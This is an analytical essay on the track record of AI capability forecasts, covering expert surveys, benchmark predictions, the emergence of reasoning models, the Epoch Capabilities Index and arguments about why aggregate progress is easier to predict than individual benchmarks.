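FRI also regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked them to forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. According to FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

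That score came from problems issued in the third quarter of 2025, and later sets may be harder. A reader added that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. With so few problems, GPT-5.2's true success rate could plausibly be from about 12 to 62 per cent. The experts were clearly wrong about the record score, but the result is weaker evidence that they had misjudged AI's programming ability.

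The other recent forecast is about METR's time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. In April and May 2026, panellists predicted the length of the longest tasks that any model would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos had reached 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left.

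The experts' forecast implied that the horizon would double about every seven months, METR's estimate for the whole period since 2019. But the horizon had recently been doubling faster. That May, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that it was doubling every 4.2 months, a rate that would take the record to about six hours by December. The question remains open until the end of the year, but much of the experts' apparent error could come from extending the older trend.

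### Forecasts that were about right, or too fast

People who follow AI closely have sometimes made much better forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey that 421 people, mostly early in their careers, answered around the start of 2025. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
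|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 matches a human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less remarkable than it looks because much of the jump had already happened. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, the successor to its first reasoning model, and reported scores of about 24 per cent on FrontierMath and 71.7 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. AI Digest updated the reference scores in its survey several weeks after releasing it. Many forecasters therefore had to judge how far a visible advance would continue, which is easier than predicting the advance itself.

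The same forecasters did worse at predicting AI's commercial effect. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2025, but the total was $30.4 billion. An out-of-date starting figure in the survey explains part of the error, but Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the corrected figure would have given only about $19 billion.

Some other forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within about two years. Early in 2026, the group graded the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 and found that progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. At that rate, the developments that the scenario fits into two years would take about three years.

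The research behind the AI 2027 scenario was less certain about the date than the scenario's title suggests. In its *Timelines Forecast*, one of two forecasters estimated that to outperform the best human programmers, an AI would need to handle tasks that take a person ten years. The other estimated six weeks. If the length of tasks AI could handle doubled every four months, that disagreement alone would move the date by about two years.

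The AI Futures Project has since moved its forecasts earlier again. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, partly because new models had longer time horizons. A company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moves the group's forecasts slightly earlier still.

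Other close observers have also changed their forecasts after a few months of results, in both directions. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) treats the absence of unusually fast progress in 2025, which its author had considered plausible, as a reason to expect later dates. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), by a METR researcher, reports that forecasts made on 14 January 2026 for the whole year already looked much too conservative the following month.

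### What was public before reasoning models

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, is the best test of whether anyone could have foreseen a change in method. Most of its ingredients were public before then. In 2021 Andy Jones showed that programs playing the board game Hex could make up for less training by searching further ahead during a game. Step-by-step prompting followed in 2022.

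In May 2023 OpenAI published the work behind the 69.6 per cent score on MATH, which a model achieved by writing many solutions to each problem and giving the most common answer. Using a second model to check each step and choose among the solutions raised the score by nearly ten points, but Steinhardt's rules excluded that result because of the data used in training. In February 2024 DeepSeek published its method for improving mathematical reasoning by reinforcement learning. In August, Charlie Snell and three colleagues reported that a small model given more computing time per answer could beat one fourteen times larger on problems the small model sometimes solved.

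In July 2023, *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) gave the clearest early estimate of how far inference compute, the computing power a model uses while answering, could replace training compute. On most language tasks, Villalobos and Atkinson expected 10 to 100 times more inference compute to match about 10 times more training compute. On tasks that required a chain of reasoning, they thought 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute could match about 100 times more training compute.

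GPT-4 used roughly a hundred times as much training compute as GPT-3. Villalobos and Atkinson therefore concluded that, on some tasks, existing models could perform like a model larger than any yet built. A reader in 2023 could have inferred that a large gain was available and that reasoning tasks would benefit most. Later data support the estimate. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that a model with a tenth of a larger model's training compute matched it on a science exam by writing about 14 times as much text per answer.

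But Villalobos and Atkinson did not predict o1. They gave no numerical estimate for step-by-step reasoning, the technique that mattered most, and did not discuss training a model to reason for longer. They also expected companies to reserve model versions that used much more inference compute for internal work or a few customers. OpenAI instead sold o1-preview to the public.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, came closer in *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He argued that models could already use a few minutes' worth of thinking, and that letting them use months' worth would unlock a large gain. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* quotes the passage under the heading "test-time compute overhang", and *Situational Awareness Summarized Part 1* lists slow, deliberate reasoning among the gains Aschenbrenner expected in the next few years. He foresaw the general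 form of the advance, but only three months before o1-preview, and his forecast ran to 2027 without singling out that autumn.

Other informed people read the evidence differently. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, also from mid-2024, collected research in which language models failed at planning, scheduling and unfamiliar visual puzzles. It raised the possibility that they might be incapable of general reasoning, in which case extrapolating past trends would be a poor guide to future progress. In *2025 in AI predictions*, a forecaster who had wrongly bet that models would keep failing a word puzzle attributes the error especially to reasoning models.

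Noam Brown of OpenAI says on Sequoia Capital's podcast *Training Data* that the team that built o1 believed something in this direction was promising, but that the path to it was never clear. Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* reports his view that reasoning models could have worked only after GPT-4, because weaker models gain too little from extra thinking. If he is right, a forecaster who knew this could have ruled out dates before GPT-4 came out in March 2023, but would not have known how long after that reasoning models would arrive.

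By the summer of 2024, a careful reader of the published evidence could have given a high probability to large gains from longer reasoning within a few years. The evidence also pointed to mathematics and programming, where software can check answers, as likely areas for those gains. It gave no good reason to expect them in September 2024 rather than in 2025 or 2026.

### How large the jump was

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a broader measure of the jump than a single mathematics score. The best model scored 125.8 in March 2023 and 130.0 in June 2024, a rise of about 3.4 points a year. In September 2024 o1-preview scored 135.9. By AI Impacts' method,

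discontinuity = (135.9 − 130.0) ÷ 3.4 − 0.25 ≈ 1.5 years

The 0.25 is the three months since the last record, expressed in years. A 1.5-year advance matters a great deal in AI, but it is far below the ten years that AI Impacts calls substantial.

The estimate of o1-preview's lead depends on the period used to set the earlier trend, and progress was unusually slow in the fifteen months before June 2024 because GPT-4 stayed ahead for so long. Epoch AI estimates that the index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. That implies an earlier rate of roughly 8 points a year, which would put o1-preview only about six months ahead of trend. Epoch AI's estimate also dates the faster growth to several months before the first reasoning model, although the exact date of a change in trend is hard to establish.

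The full version of o1 followed in December 2024 and scored 142.3, about three years ahead of the slow trend and one year ahead of the longer one. Progress has since continued at close to the faster rate, so the index shows both a jump and a lasting rise in the growth rate.

Part of the gain came from letting models use more inference compute. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes 10 to 20 times as much with extended thinking on. The measured gain therefore depends on how much inference compute the tester allows.

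Scores on a single test can jump much more than the index does. OpenAI reported that its previous flagship, GPT-4o, solved 12 per cent of the problems on a difficult American mathematics contest, while o1 solved 74 per cent.

### Why a total can be easier to predict than its parts

ARC-AGI-3 is a more recent example. It consists of small games whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reported a best AI score of about 0.5 per cent when it released the games in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September.

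Those scores are from ARC Prize's standard software for connecting models to the games. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with different software, which used OpenAI's methods for managing the model's memory of a game. Because the higher score came from a change of software, 62.7 per cent is the fair figure to compare with March.

The Epoch index stayed very close to its trend. Adding 15 points a year to GPT-5's August 2025 score of 150 gives about 166 for September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167.

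A steady rise in general ability can produce a sudden rise on one test. Epoch's method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's general capability, D is the capability at which it gets half the answers right, and a is how steeply the score rises around that point. Suppose that D is 160, a is 0.4, and capability starts at 133 and increases by 15 points a year. The score rises by less than one percentage point in the first year, from under 1 to 77 per cent in the second, and by another 23 percentage points in the third. Nearly all of the rise in the score comes in the second and third years, although capability grows by the same amount in all three.

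Scores on benchmarks that differ in difficulty rise steeply at different times, so some are climbing quickly while others are still near zero or already close to their maximum. Combining them gives a much smoother curve, just as a model's average loss can fall smoothly while it learns separate skills abruptly.

Averaging across tests also cancels some of the random error in forecasts. Suppose the yearly gain on each of 40 tests typically differs from its forecast by 20 points. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the average gain is only about 3 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, because a new method or a chip shortage affects many tests at once, it is about 10 points. Averaging therefore reduces the effect of surprises in individual tests, but not of one that affects the whole field.

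The S-curve doesn't fully explain the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores. At 15 points a year, general capability would have risen by only about 7 points between March and September. That would raise the score from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent only if the curve were about twice as steep as in the example. Either the benchmark is unusually sensitive to general ability, or models improved at this kind of puzzle faster than at most other tasks, perhaps because developers worked on such puzzles. Nobody could have told which from the March score, because a score so close to zero gives little information about the position or steepness of the curve.

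Epoch AI created the index in 2025, so nobody could have used it to predict reasoning models in 2024. Yudkowsky's objection that people find smooth curves afterwards partly applies to the smooth trend before the index was created. The index's close fit since GPT-5 is better evidence, though that covers only about a year.

### Mistaking today's systems for tomorrow's

A forecaster who correctly predicts the total amount of AI progress can still be badly wrong about what AI will do. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that people repeatedly imagine future AI as a better version of whatever exists when they write. In 2013 the economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne assumed that computers could do only tasks for which a programmer could write out the rules. Neural networks soon learned many tasks for which nobody could write such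 rules.

After AlexNet, many successful systems sorted data into categories or predicted a number, so economists began to describe AI as a "prediction machine". Erdil reproduces the researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of important AI abilities. It doesn't include question answering, programming, mathematics or generating images, which by 2025 were among the most important things AI could do.

Economic forecasts can also assume that AI will not gain new abilities. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise output by about 0.7 per cent over ten years. In Erdil's rough reconstruction of the calculation, language models could affect 20 per cent of tasks, 23 per cent of those would be worth paying to automate, and automation would cut their cost by about 15 per cent. The estimate is reasonable for a cheaper version of the AI of 2024, but it leaves out tasks that AI could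 not yet do. Reasoning models arrived the same year and improved some abilities that critics had thought language models lacked.

Erdil thinks trends are more reliable for tasks AI can already do a little. For tasks it can't do at all, he prefers to start from the computing power and data the human brain needs. The brain shows that such tasks are possible, but this method gives only a very rough date for when AI might do them. Companies can already match his estimates of the brain's computing power and, for most tasks, its training data, but they don't have an equally good learning algorithm.

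To estimate when someone will find a suitable algorithm, Erdil assumes that the search could require anything from the computing power already spent on AI to the most that evolution could have used, a range of at least fifteen orders of magnitude. If cumulative computing grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of these, which gives up to about a 20 per cent chance of finding the algorithm by then. Erdil halves this because the model may be wrong, then says that the true figure should be significantly higher than 10 per cent because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power. His method doesn't assume that future AI will resemble today's, but the estimate depends mostly on how he spreads the probability over a range that nobody has been able to narrow.
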